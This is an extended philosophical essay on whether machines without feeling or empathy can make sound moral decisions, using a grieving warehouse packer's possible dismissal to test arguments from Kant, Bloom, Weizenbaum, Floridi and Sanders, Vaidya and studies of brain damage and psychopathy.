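Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, were writing about weapons that would choose their own targets. They looked for objections that better engineering could never remove. A blog post about their paper, *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), sets out one of these objections as follows:

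1. For a machine to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Moral philosophers have argued for the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a set of rules is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further, saying that people judge each case by its particulars, without general principles. The warehouse's four-week rule is a good example of the problem McDowell describes.

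The first premise is much weaker. Purves and colleagues hardly defend it, apparently because they take it as obvious that robots follow step-by-step instructions. Robots do in a sense, but as the blog post points out, the instructions in machine learning are for generalising from examples, so nobody has to write down any moral principles. Language models are a clearer example of this than anything available in 2015. None of the numbers that make up such a model is a written rule for how much a bereavement counts.

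So the argument seems to use "codifiable" in two senses. If the word means that some computation could produce the right judgements, the first premise is plausible, but the failure of rulebooks doesn't show that no such computation exists. McDowell may well be right that nobody can state all the principles, if that is what the word means, but a system that learns from cases doesn't need anyone to state them. Dancy's view might even count in favour of such systems, since he thinks people manage without principles too.

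Purves and colleagues also cite the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a list of instructions could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge, but his argument is again about explicit rules. They also mention the view that moral judgement requires conscious experience, and Semler (2025) lists their paper among those that doubt artificial moral agency because machines lack consciousness. The argument from consciousness may succeed, but it is close to Véliz's and doesn't depend on whether anyone can write morality down.

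### Right verdicts without right reasons

Purves and colleagues' other objection would apply even to a machine whose verdicts were perfect. They ask us to imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but doesn't care that he is harming anyone. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war. Purves and colleagues think that acting rightly requires acting for the right reasons. They say a machine can't act for reasons at all, because it has no beliefs about what counts as a reason and can't hold a consideration in mind.

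Reasons matter at work too. Suppose a manager dismisses a packer because he dislikes the man's accent, but the packer has performed so badly for so long that any fair manager would have dismissed him. The packer can still complain about the reason, although he would have lost his job anyway. A machine that can't act for reasons can't act for bad ones, so it would give him no such complaint. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) makes a similar point about soldiers. They are likely to act for the right reasons but aren't guaranteed to, so it may be morally preferable to deploy a weapon that can't act for the wrong ones.

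That defence is less convincing for a scoring system trained on past dismissals. If the manager who disliked accents made many of those decisions, the system might give lower scores to the same kinds of people. His dislike would then still affect who lost their jobs, even though the system had no bad reason of its own.

*Should we stop killer robots?* also asks whether acting for the right reasons is worth making more mistakes. In its invented comparison, a human soldier with sound moral judgement selects the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the battlefield, while a machine that can't use moral reasons does so only 5% of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues concede some of this but reply that the ethics of war requires combatants to act for the right reasons. It's less clear that the ethics of employment requires this so strictly, although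 most people think motives matter. Valuing right reasons because they lead to better decisions in new cases doesn't help here, since the objection was supposed to apply even when the verdicts are perfect.

Purves and colleagues describe their objection as a strong reason against such weapons, but one that significantly better performance could outweigh. They also accept the odd consequence that it applies to a smart landmine that chooses whom to kill, but not to an ordinary one that kills whoever steps on it, even though the smart one might spare civilians. By the same logic, the objection would count against a language model that read the packer's message and made an exception for her, but not against a timer that dismissed everyone after four weeks below target. An employer would need some other reason to choose the language model, the better of the two.

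### Tasks that machines ought not to have

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made a more sweeping claim in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that however intelligent machines become, some acts "ought to be attempted only by humans". *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) says the book is about the immorality of giving computers such tasks. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that Weizenbaum was attacking certain uses of AI, not its possibility. Showing that a computer could do the work well therefore wouldn't answer him.

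His examples included legal cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning, according to the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do*. One of his reasons was that nobody fully understands large AI programs. People may know in general how the chess computer Deep Blue worked without knowing why it made a particular move against Kasparov. An employer could likewise be unable to tell the packer why it had dismissed her.

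Weizenbaum also objected to what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, roughly the habit of taking an argument seriously only if it is about the best means to an end. He told a story about scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but didn't feel that moral grounds were enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. A supervisor might do something similar if he thought it wrong to dismiss the packer but told head office only that a replacement would cost more. That argument might save her job, but it would be useless in a year when replacements were cheap.

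Weizenbaum's claim needs an account of which tasks are off limits and why. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith offers one in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguishes reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation, which can be extremely sophisticated, as in chess programs that can beat any human player (Philosophy Now, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*). In *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith defines judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought that suits the situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

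Smith's use of the word "dispassionate" separates his view from the popular argument. A supervisor who considered the packer's case calmly, without sharing her grief, could meet his standard. Smith objects that nothing matters to machines, so they have no commitment to getting her case right. His book appeared in 2019, before the language models that managers now consult. But better answers from newer models wouldn't refute him, because he doesn't judge machines by the quality of their answers.

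This also makes his distinction hard to apply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) calls his conception of judgement highly idealised, and argues that it gives less clear guidance than he suggests about when to use AI. Many managers fall short of it in their everyday work. The essay adds that people worried about calculation displacing judgement long before AI. The warehouse could have applied its target and its four-week rule using pen and paper.

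In *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021) apply Smith's distinction to organisations. Their definition of judgement, unlike Smith's, explicitly includes empathy, along with imagination, reflection and valuation. They say that judgement can use reckoning, but that reckoning leaves out judgement because it treats values as fixed in advance. In their view, people work out which values matter, and how much, partly while dealing with a particular situation.

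They worry most about what relying on algorithms does to people. They describe one possible future in which algorithms make the decisions and morality becomes algorithmic. They think it naive to hope that designers can prevent this by building human values into AI, since designers would first have to turn those values into something a machine can calculate. They believe that human judgement and machine reckoning already shape decisions together, and that people's standards are shifting without their noticing. For example, fitness trackers encourage people to think of health as a set of numbers, and children who use voice assistants learn to give orders without saying "please". At the warehouse, a supervisor who looked at a dashboard for long enough might come to think that a good packer is simply someone who packs 100 parcels an hour, and forget the packer who trains all the newcomers.

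Den Hond and Moser, in *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, argue that this could happen even if a system's output were free of error and bias. They may be right, but the examples illustrate the worry more than they establish it. Rude children don't show that managers lose their judgement, and testing that would take a study of managers before and after they adopted such software. The account of the technology is also a little dated, because Moser and colleagues' claim that reckoning is insensitive to context fits scoring systems much better than language models.

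### From a son to a manager

Sparrow's best example is about a son, whose position differs from a manager's. Adam decides about Zack because he is Zack's son, and nobody minds if love affects his decision. The packer's supervisor decides because he happens to have the job. If he is on holiday, his deputy will decide, and the company hopes that she would reach the same answer. Sparrow allows that two people in the same outward circumstances may face different dilemmas because of who they are. That sounds humane for families, but at a warehouse it could mean that a packer's job depends on whose shift she works, and the colleague the company dismissed last year would have good reason to complain. Fairness between employees makes the manager's problem more like Brian's, where it shouldn't matter who does the sum.

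A decision can also be serious without being personal in Sparrow's sense. If Zack had died, a transplant service might well have used a scoring formula to rank the patients waiting for his kidneys. Lives depend on that ranking, yet most people wouldn't call it a caricature of moral reasoning. Many would be more worried if a surgeon chose the patients according to her own life history.

But a decision made in a role is still partly personal. Besides deciding what the company should do about the packer, the manager has to decide whether he is willing to do it. If he thought the policy cruel, "I was only applying the rules" would be a poor excuse, and he might regret applying them for years. Purves and colleagues consider a similar objection, that soldiers act for the state and not for themselves. They reply that we still care about a police officer's intentions when she is carrying out her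 official duties. So Sparrow's argument applies fairly well to the manager's own conduct, even if the company's decision should be the same whoever is on duty.

If software dismisses the packer by itself, no manager has to look at her case and ask whether he can go through with it. Sparrow would say, much as Véliz does, that the designers or users of the software are then responsible. That seems right, but they made their choice about packers in general, perhaps two years before her husband died. How much she loses depends on whether managers use their chance to refuse. Some would stand up for her, but others have never refused anything. A policy written carefully in advance may also be kinder than a manager's decision at the end of a long shift.

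### What the view implies for dismissal

Neither Sparrow nor Moser and colleagues discuss dismissal, but we can infer roughly what they should say. Sparrow could accept the company using software to calculate the packer's output and find out how long grief usually affects people's work, and a manager asking it for suggestions. But a person has to make the decision and be prepared to answer for it. Sparrow adds that when the stakes are high enough, the responsibility of designers and users for outcomes they couldn't foresee may be a strong reason not to use AI. Losing an income weeks after losing a husband is plausibly serious enough, though Sparrow doesn't say where the threshold lies.

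Moser and colleagues are stricter and want organisations to use AI for reckoning but never for judgement. Software could report that the packer averages 70 parcels an hour, but it shouldn't weigh her bereavement against her colleagues' extra work. This limit is hard to keep to in practice. Once a report has listed her first among poor performers, it has already influenced how her manager sees her, which is the sort of effect Moser and colleagues warn about.

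If Purves and colleagues' argument carries over from weapons, it gives employers a reason not to automate dismissals, though sufficiently better decisions by the software could outweigh it. The reason is presumably weaker than in war, because dismissal doesn't kill anyone and a company can reverse it. Sparrow's demand is harder to meet by improving the software, but it is also hard for managers to meet. A manager who signs whatever the software recommends is doing what Adam did with his app, so human review would satisfy Sparrow only if the reviewer actually made the decision.

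## The view that sound moral decisions do not need feeling

A manager who tells his deputy to leave her feelings out of a decision and be fair usually assumes that she can decide well without them. Many philosophers and psychologists agree that a sound decision doesn't depend on feeling, or at least not on sharing anyone else's feelings. If they are right, the popular argument's premise that decisions like the packer's need empathy is false, and it matters much less whether software has any. But they disagree about what a sound decision needs instead, and some of them would be unhappy to have their views used to defend machines.

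### Kant on sympathy and duty

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), describes a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. Kant calls this help amiable and praiseworthy but denies that it has true moral worth. Then the man's own grief leaves him unmoved by other people's troubles, but he still helps them because it is his duty. Kant says that his actions now have moral worth for the first time.

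Kant objects that sympathy leads to the right action only by luck. He compares it to the love of honour, which sometimes happens to serve the common good. Vilhauer (2024), in *Kant on Rational Sympathy*, borrows an example from the philosopher Barbara Herman, in which an onlooker feels sympathy for a man struggling to move a heavy load and helps him, but the load is stolen. Kant also mentions, in his lectures, a judge so overwhelmed by sympathy that he fails to pass a just sentence.

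The dutiful person acts on a principle that he could want everyone to follow. Suppose the packer's supervisor wants to keep her on because he likes her. He probably wouldn't want every supervisor to keep on the people they like, since his own boss may not like him. But he could want every supervisor to give a good worker time to recover from a serious loss, and that principle protects the packer whether or not he likes her.

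This argument is mainly about what makes a person's action admirable. A sympathetic supervisor may reach the right verdict too, so the story of the grieving man doesn't show that feeling makes decisions worse. It also doesn't show that something with no feelings could decide well, because the grieving man still has respect for the moral law. Kant says in a footnote that this respect is a feeling, though one that reason produces.

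Misselhorn (2022) says in *Artificial Moral Agents* that machines can't strictly be moral agents in Kant's sense, because they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. She places a machine that explicitly reasons about morality somewhere between a person who acts from duty and Kant's prudent merchant, who charges everyone the same price because it is good for business.

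The standard objection to Kant is that his dutiful helper is cold. His contemporary Friedrich Schiller wrote a verse in which a man worries that he can't be virtuous because he enjoys helping his friends, and is told to try to despise them and then help them with aversion. Vilhauer thinks this is unfair, because Kant never tells anyone to avoid sympathy. Kant removes the grieving man's sympathy only to show what duty can do without it. But a serious version of the objection remains. If the packer learned that her supervisor had kept her job open out of duty and felt nothing for her, she might be grateful and still find it chilling.

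Kantians can reply that Kant later gave sympathy a larger role. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that active sympathy is a duty, and that compassion moves us to do what the thought of duty alone would not. Vilhauer explains this by distinguishing natural sympathy, which spreads between people like an infection, from rational sympathy, in which we deliberately imagine another person's point of view and come to feel something like what they feel, with reason in control. Interpreters disagree about whether rational sympathy is part of moral motivation or only assists it. Fahmy (2009) argues in *Active Sympathetic Participation* that both Kant's critics and his defenders have underestimated the duty of active sympathy.

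This reply makes Kant more humane, but less useful to anyone arguing that moral decisions do not need feeling. If Vilhauer is right, a good person needs feeling that reason controls. The case for an unfeeling decider then has to rest on Kant's more austere view of 1785, which faces the objection about coldness.

### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom has a more practical complaint. He attacks affective empathy in *Against Empathy* (2014), an essay with the same title as Prinz's paper, and developed the argument in a 2016 book. He doesn't object to cognitive empathy as such, and he says he isn't against compassion or kindness. Instead of affective empathy, he recommends "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others" (quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*), which is roughly empathic concern directed by reasoning.

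Bloom mainly objects that affective empathy is unfair. He says that people feel it more readily for those who are attractive, look like them or share their nationality. It also attaches people to particular individuals, regardless of how many others are affected. The American Scholar's *Feeling No Pain* gives the example of a baby who has fallen down a well. People easily feel for the baby, but find it much harder to feel for a large number of nameless people in equal danger.

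A warehouse packer is in tears in her supervisor's office, while her colleagues are out on the floor. She is 30 parcels an hour short, so if 15 colleagues share the work, each packs two more an hour, which is too little to upset anyone. If two of those colleagues fell equally far behind, the other 13 would each have about seven extra parcels an hour to pack. The supervisor's feelings for the woman in front of him would probably stay the same, so someone has to calculate the extra work for the others.

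Bloom also thinks that empathy is exhausting. He says the best doctors and therapists don't feel their patients' suffering. The same may be true of a personnel manager who sees distressed workers every week. If she shared all their distress, she might start avoiding them.

Malik (2017), in *A World with Too Little Empathy*, contrasts Bloom with Barack Obama, who complained of an "empathy deficit", and the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who traces evil to the erosion of empathy. Part of this disagreement is about what "empathy" means. If cruel people lack concern for their victims, Bloom can agree that something has gone badly wrong with them, because he never proposed getting rid of concern. Critics also complain that he wins by defining empathy narrowly, as Isern-Mas and Gomila say of Prinz. He does, but he is open about it, and many people have this narrow sense in mind when they say that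 a machine can't feel for the packer.

In *Against Bloom*, Masterson (2020) challenges the substance of Bloom's view, defending the fellow-feeling Adam Smith described and questioning whether we would, or even could, be better off without empathy. A follower of Smith can add that bias in our feelings is a reason to correct them, which is the purpose of Smith's impartial spectator. Concern needs correcting too. Even if the supervisor shares neither person's feelings, he may care more about the packer than about the man he dismissed last year. If reasoning can correct his concern, it isn't obvious why it couldn't correct his empathy. Bloom's best answer is that concern distorts decisions less to begin with, but that is an empirical claim, and experiments on biased empathy test only part of it.

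Bloom thinks a good decision gives fair weight to everyone's interests, including those of people out of sight. He offers much less support for a decider with no concern at all, since his ideal manager still cares about the packer. Someone who accepts everything he says could still make the popular argument by replacing "empathy" with "concern".

### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, go further and argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* sets out the usual account, in which a moral agent must at least choose its acts freely. Floridi and Sanders instead require that it can respond to its surroundings, change its state without a stimulus, and change the rules by which its state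 changes.

Whether something meets these conditions depends on what the observer looks at, which they call the level of abstraction. An employee who sees only an AI manager's messages is at a different level from an engineer who can read its code. A formula that flags anyone who misses the target for four weeks would not qualify, because it never alters its own rules. A version that retrained itself every month on who had stayed and who had left might well qualify as an agent and still treat grieving workers worse than the old one did, because the conditions do not require an agent to act well.

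Floridi and Sanders judge whether an agent is good by setting a threshold on its observable behaviour. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it. For example, a company might require that nobody loses their job until someone has asked them why their output fell. The company could easily audit this by checking its records. But the definition includes no method for choosing the threshold, and that choice is most of the moral problem. The definition is also harsh, since a manager who made one unfair dismissal in thirty years would count as evil.

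Floridi and Sanders deliberately treat whether an agent acts well and who is responsible as separate questions. Critics think this gives the machine too much credit. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that if the designer can see that an agent runs on a fixed table of instructions, it isn't a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. *Do others mind?* defends functional tests and calls the demand for inner mental states philosophically unsound. Whether the machine is called an "agent" makes little difference to the packer, as long as nobody uses the word to excuse the company.

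### Sensitivity to moral considerations

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen offer a test closer to what people want from a manager. As Misselhorn explains, they rate machines on independence and on sensitivity to moral considerations. A hammer has neither. An autopilot is highly independent but has little or no ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has a good deal of sensitivity but hardly any independence. Wallach and Allen say a machine has functional morality if it can assess moral challenges and respond to them.

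Engineers could try to build such a machine by coding a moral theory into it, training it on many concrete cases, or combining the two. Wallach and Allen think the combination is the most promising approach. At the warehouse, this might mean setting a few firm limits, such as no dismissal without a conversation, and training the system on how experienced managers had handled past cases.

On this view, a machine succeeds if it notices what matters and responds to it, whatever it feels. Noticing might itself require feeling, though, and Wallach (2007) was unsure whether it does. He listed some possible advantages of a computer. It could consider many more options than a person, who tends to settle for the first satisfactory one. It would have no greed unless someone gave it some, and no emotions to interfere with its decisions. But he also took seriously the idea that feelings help people decide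 well, and he wondered whether a computer with empathy and a sense of pain would lose some of these advantages.

Formosa and Ryan are more confident in *Making Moral Machines*, a reply to Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who object to moral machines partly because emotions play an important role in human decisions. Formosa and Ryan accept that people may need emotions to make good decisions, but doubt that every decision-maker does, since a machine might do by other means what emotions do for us. They mention work on military robots in which engineers tried to code a functional equivalent of guilt. Such a system could become more cautious after causing harm without feeling bad about it. This makes their claim plausible, but it doesn't show that such a substitute works across the range of cases a manager meets.

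Formosa and Ryan want more than a safe machine that follows simple rules, and one of their examples shows why. A car with a built-in breathalyser won't start if the driver has drunk too much. One night the driver is a woman who has had a few drinks and is trying to escape a violent partner. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to show how hard it is to say what counts as a bad use of technology. Formosa and Ryan answer that the simple car can't consider her reasons, and that a machine able to weigh them would be better. The warehouse's four-week rule resembles the simple car. It stops a manager from keeping an idle friend on for ever, but it treats a widow the same way as the friend.

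Still, Formosa and Ryan don't think people should hand every moral decision to machines. Their best example of a decision that a machine has to make alone is a self-driving car about to crash, when there is no time to ask anyone. They say that when a decision isn't urgent, we will often prefer to make the final decision ourselves and use machines as advisers, partly because people who stop making moral decisions may lose the skill. Dismissing the packer isn't urgent in that way. So their paper makes a good case for building machines that can weigh moral considerations, but a much weaker one for letting a machine dismiss people.

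### Anger as a judgement

Everyone in this dispute so far has more or less assumed that machines have no emotions. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, attacks what he calls the naïve argument for that assumption, which is that emotions require a capacity to feel, machines can't feel, and so machines can't have emotions. He denies that every emotion requires feeling, but he doesn't claim that machines feel.

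Vaidya's main example is anger. When people are angry, they usually feel a certain way, their bodies change, and they judge that someone has wronged them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom he quotes, describes this as the judgement that someone has willingly done significant damage to me or to someone close to me, and that it would be right to punish them. Vaidya argues that only the judgement is essential, because people can learn to control the rest. For example, a union representative might be furious to hear that the company has dismissed the packer. Before the meeting he does breathing exercises he has practised for years, until his pulse is slow and he feels calm. But he still thinks that the company has wronged her, and he argues her case as hard as he can. On Vaidya's view he is still angry, which he couldn't be if the hot feeling and the racing pulse were essential to anger.

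Someone might say that the calm person's anger has turned into a milder kind, with its own feeling. Vaidya replies that every small drop in heart rate would then create a new emotion, even when the person noticed no difference. The main objection is that it seems absurd to call someone angry who feels nothing at all. Vaidya accepts that his view has this consequence and doesn't find it absurd. The calm person still holds the judgement and can act on it later, which he could not do if calming down had removed it.

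This reply shows that the judgement survives, but not that the anger does. People often believe that someone wronged them long after they have stopped being angry, and the belief still gives them a reason to act, for instance by not lending that person money again. The calm representative also differs from a machine, because he can feel anger and has learned to quieten it, while a machine may never have been able to feel anything. Even if one episode of anger can occur without feeling, it doesn't follow that a being with no capacity for feeling could be angry. Vaidya could answer that what produces anger in human beings needn't be part of what anger is, but anyone convinced by the naïve argument will probably reject that too.

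Vaidya's argument about machines relies on what philosophers call access consciousness. A system has it if information is available to it for reasoning and for controlling what it does, whether or not it has any subjective experience. His example is people with blindsight, who say they can't see a pen in front of them but reliably pick it up when told to try. Vaidya thinks that a machine with general intelligence would have this kind of consciousness and could make the judgements that constitute some emotions. His claim is therefore about machines that may exist one day. Finding a representation of anger inside a present language model wouldn't settle whether the model judges that anyone has wronged it.

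His argument does little to counter the popular argument against machines as people usually state it, because he says that sympathy, empathy and compassion, unlike anger, are essentially feelings. Even if he is right, a machine could be angry about the packer's dismissal but couldn't feel compassion for her. His argument is a bigger problem for sentimentalists such as Prinz, who base moral judgement on emotions like anger and not on empathy. They would have to explain why moral judgement requires anger that someone feels.

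### Making allowance without sharing grief

A decision-maker who feels nothing for the packer could still follow a principle about bereavement. The principle might be that if a serious loss explains why a good worker has fallen behind, she should get reasonable time to recover, and the extra work should be spread fairly in the meantime. Applying it does not require sharing her grief. A supervisor whose own son has just died, and who has no sympathy to spare, could apply it as Kant's grieving man would, and a machine could, in principle, do the same.

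It is hard to recognise when the principle applies. Suppose that another packer's daughter is dying. He can concentrate no better than the widow, but he has lost nobody yet, so a system that checks for a bereavement will find none. Or suppose that a man's output began to fall four months before his wife died, because he was bored with the job. Her death explains only part of the shortfall. A person or machine has to understand why the principle makes allowance for grief to see that it covers the father but only partly covers the bored man.

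Coldness can get in the way of this. Kant remarks that a man may be indifferent to others' suffering because he bears his own patiently and expects, or even demands, the same of everyone. A manager like that, who was back at his desk the day after his father's funeral, might sincerely accept the principle and think that reasonable time means a week. He would be wrong about what grief does to most people, not biased towards those he likes. He could correct the mistake by asking people or reading about bereavement, without feeling any more himself, but he would first have to suspect that he was wrong. A machine wouldn't generalise from its own toughness, but it could learn the same mistake if its training cases came from managers like him.

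### Judging the system by its decisions

People who hold the functional view think we should decide whether to delegate to a system by looking at its decisions. If it reliably spares the workers it should spare and dismisses only those it may fairly dismiss, they don't object to its lack of feeling. Nor do they think that fluent condolences make up for bad decisions. Bloom would probably sympathise with this view, given his worries about managers who favour likeable people. A Kantian couldn't accept it as the whole test, because Kant denies that the prudent merchant's conduct has moral worth even though his prices are perfectly fair.

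Such a judgement needs more than a count of right verdicts. Suppose a system gets 990 routine cases right and gets wrong all 10 that are as unusual as the dying daughter's. It scores 99%, but it has failed the people for whom judgement mattered most. An employer would have to test unusual cases separately. It would also have to check whether the verdicts change when it alters details that shouldn't matter, such as how well a worker writes, and details that should, such as whether the loss came before or after the slump. Somebody also has to decide which verdicts are right, which is hard when decent managers disagree. The same tests would show whether managers do any better.

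Someone can still be responsible for a decision that is delegated to a machine. Formosa and Ryan compare a machine's owner to a dog's owner, who can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it. They think regulation can settle who is responsible where this is unclear. On their approach, a law could hold the company responsible for dismissing the packer even if no one there had read her file.

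## What emotion and empathy do in human moral decisions

Formosa and Ryan doubt that every decision-maker needs emotions, but they accept that humans may need them. Researchers have looked into this mainly by studying people whose emotions are blunted and by changing how people feel just before they make a moral judgement.

Avramova and Inbar, in *Emotion and moral judgment*, separate three increasingly strong claims. The weakest is that emotions follow from moral judgements, as when someone decides that the packer's dismissal was unfair and then gets angry. A stronger claim is that emotions amplify judgements, so an angry person thinks the dismissal worse than a calm person does. The strongest is that a feeling can make people condemn something they would otherwise have thought harmless. Even the strongest claim doesn't imply that people would judge badly without emotion, which the popular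 argument requires.

### Somatic markers and brain damage

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks that bodily feelings help people decide. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, which he set out in *Descartes' Error* (1994), experience links situations to bodily states, such as a knot in the stomach. When a similar situation arises, the brain brings back some of that state, which steers the person towards or away from an option before they have finished reasoning. Suppose a manager once dismissed a grieving man and felt sick about it for weeks. He may feel a twinge when he picks up the packer's file. The twinge isn't evidence about her case, but it may make him read the file before he signs anything.

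Damasio drew on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the lower middle of the forehead. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young, Damasio and colleagues (2007) studied six such patients. Their intelligence was mostly intact, but they had weak bodily reactions to disturbing pictures, and interviews and family reports showed little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain. Everyone answered yes or no to 50 written scenarios. In 21 of these, the proposed action was emotionally upsetting, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five others.

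The patients gave ordinary answers to most of the scenarios. None of them, for example, would abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed on 13 harder ones, such as whether to smother a baby to save other people. On these, the odds of a patient saying yes were about five times the odds for either comparison group. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients were relying on explicit rules. A rule against harming people settles the easy scenarios, but in the hard ones it conflicts with a rule about doing the most good overall. Most people resolve that conflict partly through their aversion to the act, which the patients had lost.

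The sample was only six patients, and their difference from the healthy group barely reached statistical significance. But the result is probably not due to chance, because *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several studies that found the same pattern in people with frontal brain injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes.

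It's less clear that the patients judged badly. A utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever is best overall, might also say yes to the hard scenarios. We also don't know what the patients would actually have done. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the dilemmas were hypothetical, and that in a bargaining game with real money the same patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, although accepting would have left them better off. It concludes that a simple loss of emotion can't explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage usually blunts concern for others but leaves people short-tempered when provoked. If so, these patients have lost some emotions but have trouble controlling their anger, which makes them a poor model of a decision-maker who feels nothing.

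*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that such patients also tend to judge actions by their outcomes and overlook the intentions behind them, which leads them to assess accidental and attempted harm abnormally. This finding is more relevant to the packer, because a manager who did the same might look at 70 parcels an hour and treat the widow like someone who couldn't be bothered to work. But the review attributes the problem partly to the patients' difficulty in considering anything beyond what they can currently perceive, so it may be a failure of imagination as much as of feeling.

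Measurements of sweating, which increases when people are emotionally aroused, give Damasio some support. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people who sweated more in response to such dilemmas were less willing to harm one person for the greater good, while patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response before endorsing the harm. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were more aroused than other people and less willing to harm anyone. Arousal was therefore linked to moral judgment in both groups of patients, but someone may sweat because they have already decided that an act is appalling. The measurements also can't distinguish pity for the victim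 from dread of carrying out the act.

### Psychopathy

The patients in the study by Koenigs and colleagues had suffered brain injuries as adults, after decades of ordinary moral experience. People with psychopathy may never have had much empathy to learn from. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, describe the condition as a cluster of traits that includes lack of empathy, superficial charm, guiltlessness, dishonesty and poor impulse control.

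In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether people with psychopathy could tell moral rules from conventional ones. *Psychopaths and blame* explains the task, which psychologists first used with children. Even three-year-olds say that talking in class would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would be wrong whatever the teacher said. Blair's participants were psychiatric hospital patients whom the law classed as having psychopathic disorder, as *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes. They struggled with the distinction and tended to say that every transgression was wrong, even if someone in authority allowed it. Blair's explanation was that they didn't empathise with victims, so they didn't see suffering as a reason against hitting people apart from the rule.

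His sample was small, and his participants may have condemned everything firmly to look reformed and improve their chances of leaving a secure hospital. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, designed to make this strategy harder. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The result doesn't show that psychopathy makes no difference, but it counts against the idea that psychopaths as a group can't tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention.

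Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total, that used two other kinds of test. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with less principled reasons for moral choices. Both correlations are weak, so you could predict very little about someone's answers from their psychopathy alone. The unusual answers to the dilemmas also reflected more willingness to sacrifice one person to save several, which isn't obviously a mistake.

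Yet people with strong psychopathic traits behave worse than others. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) say that researchers have been puzzled by this combination of normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour. A common explanation, which Marshall and colleagues attribute to Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, is that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care.

This split is possible because people can learn a moral rule the way they learn which side of the road to drive on. A manager may know that most people think it cruel to dismiss a recently widowed packer, and say so correctly in a training session. But, as Hume argued, knowledge alone won't motivate him. If he cares only about his reputation, he will keep her on when head office is watching and may dismiss her when it isn't.

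The slogan about knowing but not caring is probably too simple, though. In the study described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, some American participants said whether they personally found various actions acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas miss part of the problem because they test abstract principles. Its participants with strong psychopathic traits made more unusual judgements about frightening people than about physically hurting them. If that holds up, a manager with such traits might condemn violence like everyone else but see little wrong in keeping the packer afraid for her job.

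Psychopathy also involves poor impulse control, and someone who cares a little about other people may still do whatever he feels like at the time. We therefore can't tell from the bad behaviour of people with psychopathy how much of it comes from a lack of empathy.

### Haidt and Greene on intuition

For much of the twentieth century, the leading psychological theory of moral judgement was Lawrence Kohlberg's, which emphasised deliberate reasoning. In 2001, Jonathan Haidt instead proposed a social intuitionist model, in which people usually judge by quick intuition first and then look for reasons to justify the judgement. Most people who hear an act of incest described, for example, immediately feel revulsion and judge it wrong, even if they have trouble saying why. Haidt calls the model social because he thinks people's reasoning mostly influences other people, by triggering new intuitions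 in them. On this model, a supervisor may decide within seconds that the packer should stay, and think of her six good years only when his boss objects.

Joshua Greene gives reasoning a larger role. In his dual-process account, automatic emotional responses compete with slower calculation. Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway train from five people towards one, but wouldn't push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, even though the numbers are the same. Greene argues that pushing someone provokes a strong emotional reaction that flipping a switch doesn't, and that this reaction usually overrides the calculation. The findings about ventromedial damage fit this well, because patients without the reaction were more willing to push.

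Greene's account supports the popular argument less than one might expect. He thinks emotion shapes many of our moral judgments, but as Marshall and colleagues explain, he has also argued that most people's refusal to push the man is irrational.

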